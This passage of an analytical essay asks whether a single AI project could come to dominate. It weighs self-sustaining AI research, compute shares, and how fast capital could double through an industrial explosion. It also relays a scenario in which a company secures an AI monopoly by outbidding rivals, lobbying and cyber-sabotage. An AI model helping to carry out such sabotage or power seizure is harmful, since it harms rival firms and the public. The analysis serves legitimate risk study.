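Hanson's other main premise is that progress in a broad field comes in many small steps. In his interview with AI Impacts, he measures lumpiness by how often papers are cited. He says that citations are distributed the same way in every academic field and that the most-cited papers receive a fairly small fraction of the total. He also mentions a record of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800, in which the largest jumps make up a small part of the total improvement. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go, seemed to him a lump, but no larger than others in seventy years of computing.

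Citations are a weak measure here because they show how much attention a paper received, not how much it improved any system. The transformer could well count as a large lump, but its inventors published it and every competitor adopted it. Even a large step therefore does not concentrate research unless its discoverer keeps it from competitors.

Measured progress in AI itself also looks fairly smooth. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about two and a half times a year on average. This required a long series of changes to the training method.

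Several developers also remain close together in ratings of their models, with no sign of one company pulling away. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives ratings from a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026 Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. Under the Elo formula, voters would prefer Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's about 53 times out of 100. DeepSeek, in sixth place, would win about 39 times out of 100 against Anthropic. Votes on ordinary questions may miss differences that matter for research, and, as with Epoch's ranking, unreleased models do not appear.

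The lumpiness premise has therefore held up better than the premise about modules, but it is now a weaker reason to doubt that a single project could prevail. Hanson argued that a small team could not produce thousands of small improvements. A small team with 30,000 agents might be able to, because small improvements that are easy to test are the kind of work AI does best.

### When software progress sustains itself

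In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably set off an "intelligence explosion". Cunningham and colleagues point out that this does not follow, because the difficulty of finding further improvements may grow faster than the machines' ability to find them.

Yudkowsky describes an extreme version, the "intelligence fizzle". Suppose that w units of thinking improve an AI by only log(w). If the AI puts that gain back into research, its total improvement is log(w + log(w)), which is hardly more. If w is 1,000, the improvement is 6.908 after the first round and 6.915 after the second.

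Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling software efficiency, so that a developer needs half as much compute to reach the same level of ability, then also doubles the research effort. The usual condition for avoiding a fizzle is that each doubling of research effort yields more than one further doubling of efficiency, which makes progress speed up. If it yields less than one, progress slows down.

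In symbols, let A be software efficiency and R research effort. A standard model of innovation has

dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β)

The exponent λ measures the gain from doing more research at the same time, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Over the long run, each doubling of R supports r = λ/β doublings of A. If R grows in proportion to A, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises over time if λ > β, that is, if r > 1.

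A modest difference in β, which measures how fast ideas become harder to find, can determine whether progress accelerates or slows. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes twelve months and λ is 1. If β is 0.8, r is 1.25 and the next two doublings take about 10.4 and 9.1 months. If β is 1.25, r is 0.8 and they take about 14.3 and 17 months.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, conclude from the available evidence that full automation could overcome diminishing returns. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* estimates r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. Much of the probability lies above 1, but the ranges extend below it. The data are also poor, because researchers have only rough measures of the effort put into software and the resulting progress.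 These estimates make self-sustaining progress plausible but are too uncertain to show that it is likely.

### Experiments need chips

The calculation above assumes that research needs only more thinking. But AI researchers learn mostly by training models and seeing what happens, which takes compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10 percent of its research compute for the final training of the models it released. The rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a product. If a developer's AI can suggest a hundred times as many ideas but its chips can test no more of them than before, most of the ideas will have to wait to be tested.

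Eth and Davidson reply that better software has historically also reduced the compute that experiments need. If a training run needs half the compute, the same chips can do twice as many runs. This is a good reply if researchers can keep testing their ideas on models of a fixed size. It is weaker if they need models nearly as large as the newest ones, because the compute per experiment may then grow as fast as the software improves.

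Economists have tried to measure how far research labor can substitute for experiments by looking at how companies respond when the price of either changes, but the results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues would like companies to randomly vary how much labor and compute their teams get. Since this would be expensive, they also suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

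Even without a shortage of chips, progress could come in spurts, because AI development may have other bottlenecks. If training involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute and AI can improve only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double until AI can improve the other too. Some processes also have a limit to how much they can improve. If a piece of code already uses half of a chip's capacity, improving the code can at most double its speed.

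Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains on tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and smaller gains in the search for new designs. This would produce rapid but uneven progress.

### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues multiply three numbers to test whether AI progress now sustains itself. The first is how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. They estimate about one, because both have roughly tripled each year. The second is how many points Epoch's index rises when efficiency grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), which they estimate at 6.5. The third is the percentage by which research productivity rises for each one-point gain on the index. Progress sustains itself if the product exceeds 1, so the third number must be more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

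Their rough estimate of the actual gain since coding agents arrived is 9 percent, which makes the product about 0.59. They conclude that AI progress is probably not yet sustaining itself, but that the feedback has been getting stronger and could soon cross the threshold.

Feedback below the threshold can still speed up progress a good deal. Suppose a developer permanently increases its research effort by 10 percent. Without feedback, its software would eventually be about 10 percent more efficient than otherwise. With a product of 0.59, the better software gives the developer better AI, which does more research, and the gain eventually levels off at about 26 percent. Above the threshold, the gain would keep growing.

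The conclusion is sensitive to one of the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that software efficiency triples every year, but they also list others. The table repeats their calculation with these estimates and leaves the other inputs unchanged. (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text.)

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | What the estimate covers | Gain in research productivity needed per index point | Product if the gain is 9% |
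|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | Pretraining of the largest models | 18% | 0.49 |
| 3 times | Pretraining | 15% | 0.59 |
| 3.5 times | All stages of training | 14% | 0.67 |
| 10 times | All stages of training | 7% | 1.2 |

Under the highest estimate, AI progress would already be sustaining itself. That row is probably too favorable, since the other inputs would be unlikely to stay the same. Research effort has also been growing faster recently. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding tools had grown a hundredfold in six months. If effort grew much faster than software improved, each doubling of effort would yield less than Cunningham and colleagues assume.

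The 9 percent figure is also weak. It relies on widely varying reports of how much faster engineers work with AI. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic has reported about 4. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses a risk report by Anthropic, warns that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also faults Anthropic for overlooking that AI research could speed up substantially before it is fully automated.

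Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, argues that the speed of AI progress alone doesn't show whether AI's feedback on its own improvement has become self-sustaining. More money, chips and researchers can produce rapid progress without such feedback, and feedback that has just crossed the threshold to become self-sustaining may be too slow for anyone to notice at first.

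Even self-sustaining progress in AI research might not spread to other fields. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow skills that improve AI software from the broad skills the rest of the economy needs. The narrow skills could improve faster and faster while the broad ones lagged, for example because there was too little data to learn them from. A project could then do most of the world's AI research without doing most of the research in medicine or materials.

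### What the companies report

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale devised by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

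Anthropic says Claude leads 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from 1 percent six months earlier. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls this the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But Anthropic's index measures how much of the work AI does, not how much faster the work gets done. The company built it from internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to rate the work. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

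OpenAI made a similar claim in *Research acceleration* (September 2026), saying that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully had needed human intervention.

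AI progress looks more dramatic on tests of particular skills. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which an AI receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and nearly reached the maximum score fifteen months later. On one research problem with a measurable score, Anthropic's agents closed 97 percent of a performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23 percent, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Success is easy to recognize in both kinds of task, but the ability to choose a worthwhile problem is harder to test.

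Work that AI does not do also limits the speed-up. The Next Web reports that as Claude writes more code, human review of the code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, describes such weak links. If AI does 90 percent of the work ten times as fast and people do the other 10 percent at the old speed, the whole job goes only 5.3 times as fast. Even if AI did its 90 percent instantly, the whole job would go only ten times as fast.

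Anthropic thinks a company of 100 people might one day do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Under Amdahl's law, a hundredfold gain requires people to spend at most 1 percent of the time they now spend on each piece of work.

Experts disagree about how much AI research tools will speed up progress. *When AI Builds AI* reports on a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a Georgetown University research center, where some participants expected a dramatic acceleration and others saw the tools as a mundane extension of existing software. Evidence since then has mostly confirmed that AI can do a large part of the work, but has shown much less about how far this speeds up progress.

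### Ninety percent of a project's research, 5 percent of the world's

None of these figures measures a project's share of the world's research. A project could have AI do nearly all of its work and still do very little of the world's research.

Suppose that people around the world produce 100 units of AI research a year, and that one project's staff produce 5 of them. The project then adds AI that produces another 45 units, so AI does 90 percent of its research. If AI also does 90 percent of everyone else's research, their output grows from 95 units to 950. The project now produces ten times as much as before, but its 50 units out of 1,000 are still 5 percent of the world's AI research.

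The project's share of the world's research rises only if it automates more of its work than others do. The table shows what happens if the project keeps automating 90 percent of its research while the rest of the world uses less AI. The last column gives the share of its own research that the project would have to automate to do half of the world's research.

| AI's share of everyone else's research | The project's share of world AI research | AI's share of the project's research needed to reach half |
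|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34% | 94.7% |
| 50% | 21% | 97.4% |
| 80% | 10% | 98.9% |
| 90% | 5% | 99.5% |

Small differences in the percentage of work automated matter much more as automation nears completion. A project that goes from 90 to 99 percent produces ten times as much, because the same people now supply a hundredth of the work instead of a tenth. A lead of a few points could therefore be decisive late in the process, though it would mean little at today's levels. The table assumes that human and AI work simply add up and that each project has enough chips to run its AI. If human review or experiments are the bottleneck, the leader's gains will be smaller.

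Anthropic's 26 percent cannot go into this calculation because it measures the share of tasks that Claude leads rather than the share of output it accounts for, and Anthropic's competitors have not published comparable figures. Business Today reports that Anthropic would like other companies to publish them regularly. Outsiders could then at least see whether one company was automating much faster than the others.

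### Feedback that runs through several projects

Cunningham and colleagues' threshold treats AI research as a single loop, but improvements also pass from one project to another. Burtsev models this with a reproduction number, which is the gain in research productivity from each improvement divided by the rate at which further improvements become harder. As with Yudkowsky's k, small gains grow if the number is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1.

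Several projects can be above 1 together even if each is below 1 alone. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of three companies has a number of 0.6 from its own work and gains 0.25 from each of the other two. The combined number is 0.6 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.1, so research across the three companies accelerates. If one company stops sharing its discoveries, the other two have only 0.6 + 0.25 = 0.85. The secretive company can still use their work, but its own number is only 0.6, and the acceleration stops for all three. In this case secrecy would raise the company's share of the world's research but slow its own progress.

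The time needed to build each new AI model also limits how fast a lead can grow. In Burtsev's model, a small lead can grow in each development cycle by at most a factor equal to the reproduction number, however many researchers a project has. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a four-month cycle, the lead would grow at most about 3.4-fold in a year. A takeoff within weeks would need a much higher reproduction number or a much shorter cycle.

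Hoarding does not have this drawback for a project whose own number is above 1, because such a project can accelerate without outside help. Hanson's local explosion requires a project like this. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 0.59, though uncertain, suggests that no company's number had risen above 1 by September 2026.

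## What share of the world's compute a project holds, and what share it would need

The number of AI researchers a project can run depends on how much compute it controls. Outsiders can estimate that compute because a few companies make nearly all AI chips and tell investors roughly how much they sell. Nobody can directly measure the cognitive labor the chips do, so compute is the closest measurable stand-in for it, though a loose one.

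The usual unit of compute is the H100-equivalent, named after an Nvidia chip. Epoch AI, in *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), divides a chip's rated number of 8-bit calculations per second by the H100's 1,979 trillion. A chip with twice the H100's rating therefore counts as two H100s.

### Where the count misleads

Calculations per second measure a chip's value for training models better than its value for running them, which also depends on how fast the chip can move data in and out of memory. Nvidia designed the H20 for China to comply with American export rules. It has about 15 percent of the H200's arithmetic power, but according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, it arguably runs finished models better than an H100 does. China probably bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. If each H20 can do an H100's work in running models,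 that count understates their AI labor almost sevenfold.

The same problem affects estimates of growth. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, global capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the world's 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. A project with newer chips than everyone else probably has a larger share of AI labor than of compute.

A project also has to divide its chips between developing models and running them for customers. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on serving customers that year, according to Epoch AI's reading of press reports. The chips used for development in turn have to be divided between running automated researchers and running their experiments.

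Chips that serve customers do a great deal of cognitive labor, but the customers direct it. A project could switch the chips it controls to its own work, though it would lose the revenue that pays for them. It couldn't do this with chips that other companies control and use to run its models. Microsoft, for example, runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, and Epoch AI thinks the chips Microsoft uses for this may have amounted to as much as a quarter of OpenAI's own compute.

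### Who owns the chips and who uses them

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. Google owned about 5 million of these, or a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent, up from 63 percent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent.

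Epoch AI starts from chipmakers' sales and divides the chips among buyers using company accounts, analysts' estimates and its own study of data centers. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding 660,000 would raise China's share to about 8 percent.

Counts of chips by location show a similar split. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an estimate, based on customs records and domestic production, that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. An earlier study, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), compiled public information on about 500 machines and put the United States at 75 percent and China at 15 percent. Its data covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, so the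 difference in China's share may come largely from the method. In the same data, companies' share rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025, so a state program that relied on public machines would now have very little compute.

The companies that own the chips mostly don't build the leading models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, so a project's share has to be measured by the compute it uses. Epoch AI's estimates of that use in December 2025 cover five developers. The last column of the table divides each estimate by the 16 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI thinks were operating then, a figure that assumes chips take three months to install.

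| Developer | Compute in use (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Share of world's operating compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |

The figure for OpenAI is the most reliable. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of power, and Epoch AI worked out how many chips this would supply, given the mix Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's spending on cloud computing gave a very similar result, 1.64 million chips. The figure for Anthropic relies on a memo to investors in which OpenAI estimated its rival's power capacity, and OpenAI had a reason to understate it.

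The five developers together used about 38 percent of the world's operating compute. If chips take six months to install, only 12 million were operating, and the five used about half. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) says that smaller developers and AI for images, biology and recommendations probably account for much of the rest.

A company may own much more compute than it has available for its own AI research. Google, for example, uses about half of its AI compute for its cloud business, whose customers include Anthropic, and some of the rest to choose which advertisements and videos to show. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gets about 40 percent of Google's operating compute. If DeepMind divides its compute as OpenAI does, its research uses about 5 percent of the world's compute, though Google owns 25 percent. OpenAI's research would also use about 5 percent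 of the world's compute.

### How large an edge a project would need

Let c be a project's share of the world's compute, and let m be the amount of useful work its software gets out of each unit of compute, if everyone else gets 1. The project then does mc units of work and the others do 1 − c, so

project's share of AI labor = mc / (mc + 1 − c)

This equals one half when m = (1 − c)/c. The calculation uses Epoch AI's compute shares but is not Epoch AI's own. It assumes all compute is available for AI labor, so it overstates the share of AI labor held by a project that uses half of its chips for something else, unless its rivals do the same.

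OpenAI, with 11 percent of the world's compute, would need to get about eight times as much out of each chip as everyone else. SpaceXAI would need about 25 times as much. Google would need three times as much if it took back every chip it rents out or uses for advertising, and more otherwise.

Cunningham and colleagues list estimates that software efficiency grows between 2.5-fold and 10-fold a year, and choose 3-fold themselves. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, a project needs 12 × ln(m)/ln(g) months of progress that nobody else shares to build an m-fold edge.

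| Project's share of compute | Edge needed for half of AI labor | Months of unshared progress at 3× a year | Months at 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 32 | 15 |
| 11% | 8.1 | 23 | 11 |
| 15% | 5.7 | 19 | 9 |
| 25% | 3 | 12 | 6 |

These estimates mostly concern the compute needed to train a model to a given level, so they are only a rough guide to how much work a chip does when it runs a model.

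No developer is known to have a lead of even a year. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones overall and six or seven months behind in cyber capabilities. A four-month lead gives an edge of 1.4 at the slower rate of progress in the table and 2.2 at the faster one, so a project would need 41 or 32 percent of the world's compute to do half of the world's AI labor. With a seven-month lead, it would need 34 or 21 percent. Copying would shrink any of these leads, and the best closed rivals are usually closer behind than open models.

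If AI made software progress ten times as fast inside one project and nowhere else, the 23 months in the second row would take about ten weeks. The compute threshold is therefore much less of an obstacle for a project whose research has become self-sustaining, and being first to reach that stage may matter more than having a few more percentage points of the world's compute.

The formula compares a project with the average of everyone else, so it doesn't show how strong the closest rivals are. Suppose OpenAI had an edge of eight over the smaller users of compute, but the other four developers in the first table had an edge of four over those users. OpenAI's 11 percent of the compute would then do about a third of the world's AI labor instead of half. To reach half, OpenAI would need an edge of nearly 16 over the smaller users. If two leading projects have equally good software and equally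 many chips, neither can do more than half of the labor, however far behind the others are.

### Adding human labor to the other side

People do cognitive labor too, and nearly all of them work outside any one project. Let h be the amount they do, measured against the work all the world's AI chips would do with ordinary software. The edge a project needs for half of all cognitive labor, human and machine, becomes

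m = (1 − c + h) / c

There is no good estimate of h. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, guesses that a gigawatt of chips could do the work of about a million white-collar workers if AI were able to do their whole jobs, which he says it is not. At OpenAI's ratio of power to compute, the chips operating at the end of 2025 drew about 17 gigawatts, enough to do the work of 17 million such workers. If we assume, for illustration, that a billion people do mainly mental work, h is about 60.

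| Project's share of compute | Edge needed if h = 0 | If h = 1 | If h = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 39 | 1,200 |
| 11% | 8.1 | 17 | 550 |
| 15% | 5.7 | 12 | 410 |
| 25% | 3 | 7 | 240 |

On these assumptions, no project could have come near half of the world's cognitive labor with 2025's chips. But h falls quickly as AI grows. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If that continued, h would fall from 60 to 1 in a little under four years. If everyone's software also became three times as efficient each year, the fall would take less than two. The formula assumes AI that can fully replace a worker, so it would overstate what a less capable system adds.

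Human labor hardly matters if the contest is over AI research alone. Half a million human researchers (again an invented figure) working against the project would equal only about 3 percent of the 17 million AI workers of equal ability. With them, a project with 15 percent of compute would need an edge of 5.9 instead of 5.7. So a project could do most of the world's AI research with a much smaller edge than it would need to do most of the world's thinking.

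### How a project could raise its share

Better software tends to bring a project more compute. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, says on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a megawatt of AI compute costs $10 million to $15 million a year and that Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from one. A project that earns more from each chip than its rivals can outbid them for chips. Forethought suggests that a company with a temporary lead in AI might secure that lead by outbidding its rivals for the vast majority of compute.

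Some rivals already prefer to sell their compute. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed to pay xAI (now SpaceXAI) up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of its successor. Colossus 1 alone would have raised Anthropic's share of the world's compute at the end of 2025 from 7.4 to 9.3 percent. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure, and its spending was growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

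Investors and suppliers can help finance chips before a project has the revenue to pay for them. Nvidia has offered $100 billion of credit support for an OpenAI data center in Ohio, according to The Information's *Nebius and CoreWeave Tout Short-Term Cloud Deals, While AWS Goes Long*. A project can also own more of its chips. Dylan Patel says OpenAI is developing its own chips and Anthropic is buying Google's.

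A project that buys a large part of the world's new chips can raise its share of compute faster when the total is growing quickly, because new chips then make up more of the total. Suppose a project has 10 percent of the world's compute and gets half of all new chips. If the total triples in a year, the project ends the year with 37 percent. If the total grows by only 30 percent, it ends with 19 percent.

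Dylan Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic together to take about 30 percent of new compute in 2026 and 40 to 50 percent in 2027, and to control most of the world's usable compute by the end of 2028. These forecasts are consistent with each other. If the two companies start with 18 percent of a stock that triples each year, they would have about 26 percent at the end of 2026 and 39 percent at the end of 2027. If they then took three quarters of new chips, they would have 63 percent at the end of 2028. Epoch AI's simpler illustration assumes that they start at 20 percent and that their compute grows a third faster than the world's, which gives them 47 percent by the end of 2028.

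If the two companies divided Patel's total equally, each would have about 31 percent. Either one would need an edge of 2.2 to reach half of the world's AI labor, which is about eight and a half months of unshared progress at the slower rate. But it would also need that edge over the other company, which would have as many chips.

### What limits concentration

Buying most of the world's compute would raise its price. Dylan Patel thinks the two companies would have to pay $25 million to $50 million a megawatt to take about 70 percent in 2028. For the 100 gigawatts he has in mind, they would pay $2.5 trillion to $5 trillion a year, or 2 to 4 percent of today's world output. Their combined revenue in late 2026 was running at about $118 billion a year. Patel calls the goal very aggressive. He adds that the companies earn less per megawatt when they hold back their best models for safety reasons,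 which weakens them in the bidding.

Chipmakers cannot expand production quickly enough to keep the price down. The most advanced chips require machines from ASML, which need mirrors from the German company Carl Zeiss. Dylan Patel expects about 100 of these machines in 2030. Dwarkesh Patel objects that the profits are so large that someone will pay to expand production. Dylan Patel agrees that this will happen eventually, but doubts it will within three years because every supplier in the chain would have to expand. The shortage limits the world's total compute more than any one project's share of it. Once a few projects have most of the chips, though, their compute can grow no faster than the world's. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold yearly growth would then require spending on chips and data centers to more than double every year, starting from about $1 trillion.

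Power is a tighter constraint on any single site. Pilz and colleagues found that the power needs of the leading AI supercomputer doubled every year, reaching 300 megawatts in March 2025. On that trend, the leader in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. They think developers may avoid needing that much power in one place by spreading a training run over several sites. A company could therefore hold a large share of compute without one enormous data center, although it would still need the electricity.

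Antitrust law is a weaker obstacle than it seems. American law allows a company to become dominant by outbidding rivals, but not to keep a monopoly by shutting them out, and regulators can challenge mergers. Cases are also slow. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and in August 2024 the court ruled that Google had broken the law. Forethought imagines a leading AI company fighting such a case in court while it uses its monopoly to acquire factories.

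The owners of the chips are a more immediate obstacle. Google, Amazon and Microsoft rent compute to AI developers while building models of their own, and Dylan Patel wonders whether they would sell as much as OpenAI and Anthropic want. If it became clear that a project renting its chips was about to pull decisively ahead, the owners would have a strong reason not to renew its contracts when they expired, and they might also have the software to use the chips themselves.

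Export controls limit the compute of Chinese projects and so raise the share held by American ones. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading chipmaker, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and about 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. But the controls can loosen, and a January 2026 rule could permit the sale of up to one million H200-class chips to China, according to IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). Epoch AI counts an H200 as one H100-equivalent, so a million of them would nearly double the AI compute that Chinese companies legally owned at the end of 2025.

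A government could remove several of these limits at once by overruling the cloud companies, setting aside antitrust law, giving data centers priority for electricity and merging competing developers into one project. If the United States put all the AI compute on its territory into a single program, c would be about 0.72, and the program could do half of the world's AI labor with software only 39 percent as efficient as everyone else's. A Chinese program with 10 percent of the world's AI compute would need software nine times as efficient as everyone else's to do half, which would take two years of unshared progress at the slower rate. The American program would lose a lot of revenue, however, because the same chips now serve customers all over the world, whose payments finance the next generation of chips.

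## Turning a lead in cognitive labor into factories and resources

A project that controlled nearly all the world's cognitive labor would still control less than half of world output, because production also needs physical labor, machines and materials, and other people control nearly all of those. An AI can tell a German machinist how to cut a part faster, but it can't cut the part itself until somebody gives it a machine. The ore, the power station and the land under the factory also have owners.

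### What a monopoly on thinking would earn

Suppose output is C^0.4 × P^0.6, where C is cognitive labor, P is all physical inputs, and the exponents are invented. If the owner of each input receives what an extra unit of it adds to output, a project that owned all the cognitive labor would earn 40 percent of world income, however large C became. To earn half, it would also have to own a sixth of the physical inputs. This formula is fairly favorable to the project because it lets plentiful cognitive labor substitute for scarce physical inputs. If cognitive labor substitutes less easily, as in the weak-link models, its share of income falls as its quantity grows.

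A monopolist could charge more than this. Suppose its AI raises everybody else's output from 100 to 300 and no one else sells a comparable AI. The company could charge nearly all of the extra 200, which is two thirds of world output, without owning any factories. But that income would collapse as soon as a rival sold similar AI, and the factories built in the meantime would belong to the customers. A company that wants to stay ahead after its monopoly ends has to turn the income into physical capital before then.

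### One company against $400 trillion

Forethought works through this case at the end of its essay on outgrowing the world. The company first gains a monopoly on frontier AI. It outbids its rivals for compute, and might also protect the monopoly by lobbying for favorable rules, sabotaging rivals with cyberattacks or making the government depend on its services.

Another company may automate its own AI research and acquire as many chips within months or years. Before that happens, the first company has to own more physical capital than the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion of it. Buying that much at $1 trillion a year, which is more than the US government spends on physical capital, would take 400 years, so the company needs machines that build more machines. Davidson generously assumes that it acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and then has nine months before it loses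 its edge. If its capital doubles every month, it ends with $512 trillion (2⁹ trillion) and wins. If its capital doubles every two months, it ends with about $23 trillion, far too little to win.

In general, the company needs log₂(400/K) doublings, where K is its starting capital in trillions of dollars. Starting from $1 trillion takes about 8.6 doublings, so with a doubling time of one year the monopoly would have to last about 8.6 years without interruption. Starting from $10 trillion takes 5.3 doublings, only 3.3 fewer. Shortening the doubling time would help far more than starting with more money.

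Continued spending doesn't help much either. If the company starts with $1 trillion, doubles its capital every year and also buys another $1 trillion of equipment each year, it needs 7.4 years instead of 8.6.

The calculation holds the rest of the world still, which favors the company. If the company's capital doubles every D years and everyone else's every d years, the time it needs is

log₂(400/K) / (1/D − 1/d)

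With D at one year and d at two, the company needs 17 years. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes Hanson as expecting the whole world economy to double every few months or faster after a transition of roughly a decade. If so, D and d would be about equal, and the company would never catch up, however fast it grew. To catch up, it has to grow much faster than others while selling them AI to pay for its machines.

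The $1 trillion also has to be the right kind of capital. Anthropic's spending commitments come close to that sum, but the data centers they fund can't produce steel or machine tools.

### How quickly factories could copy themselves

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes how physical production might speed up once AI can do people's mental work. At first, AI would direct human workers. Better instructions might double each worker's output, better management might triple a firm's, and people leaving office jobs might double the number of manual workers. Together these would raise output roughly tenfold. After that, robots would replace the workers and build more robots. In the last stage, very small machines would do the building.

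Forethought bases its estimate for the robot stage on American manufacturing, which in 2022 produced value equal to about half that of the physical capital it used. If all of that value went into new factories, this capital would double in about two years. Running factories day and night under better management might cut this to a year or less. Forethought calls its work a rough research note, and elsewhere it expects the first doublings to take "a few years".

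A robot can pay for itself much faster than this. One that costs $30,000 and runs around the clock, doing work that would pay a person $30 an hour, earns back its price in about six weeks. But that price is possible only if a robot factory already exists, along with the steelworks and power stations that supply it. Doubling the whole economy requires building all of those as well.

Damon Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) estimates the fastest rate at which the economy could grow if robots did all the work and all output were reinvested. Binder, a senior researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, uses American government tables that record what each of 398 industries buys from the others and what equipment it owns. With 2017 production methods and factories running as they do now, he finds that the economy would double in about 1.2 years. Running plants around the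 clock shortens this, while building delays and costlier mining lengthen it. With all of these included, he gets between nine months and 1.2 years, or between 1.2 and 2.2 years if people consume a sizable part of the output instead of reinvesting it.

These speeds are for an economy already arranged for growth, unlike today's. Machinery makes up about 1 percent of American output but would make up 17 percent in the fastest-growing economy. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the changeover. In its model, output of machinery and metals doubles within months because it is now so small. Energy takes about four years to double once construction delays are included, then about two years to double again. Tearing down surplus buildings for their parts saves a few months at most. A company trying to buy $1 trillion of machine tools and steelworks quickly would run into the same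 shortage and bid up the price of everything it needed.

Production methods could also change once labor is nearly free. A factory would need no offices, and machines that wear out quickly would make sense if they were cheap. Some old methods would become attractive again. For example, a steel mill of 1947 employed many more people than a modern one but tied up less capital per ton. The third part puts the doubling time with existing or historical methods at four to eight months. One reader estimated five weeks for a machine shop that copies itself, mostly by making everything five times smaller, because many industrial processes run faster at a small scale. The tiny shops would later have to build full-sized ones.

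New technology might allow even faster growth, and energy is the best place to look for a limit. If making a solar panel takes 100 units of energy and the panel produces 10 a day, it takes ten days to produce the energy used to make it, which limits how fast an economy running on such panels can grow. The fourth part designs a very light solar system, meant to last only a year, and finds that it could double in ten days to a month. Today's utility-scale solar takes about 1.6 years to produce the energy used to build it. The limit of ten days to a month accounts only for energy, and Binder thinks that chips, robots and vehicles, with their long supply chains, might hold growth back more.

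The table turns these estimates into the length of monopoly that Davidson's company would need, if everyone else's capital stayed at $400 trillion.

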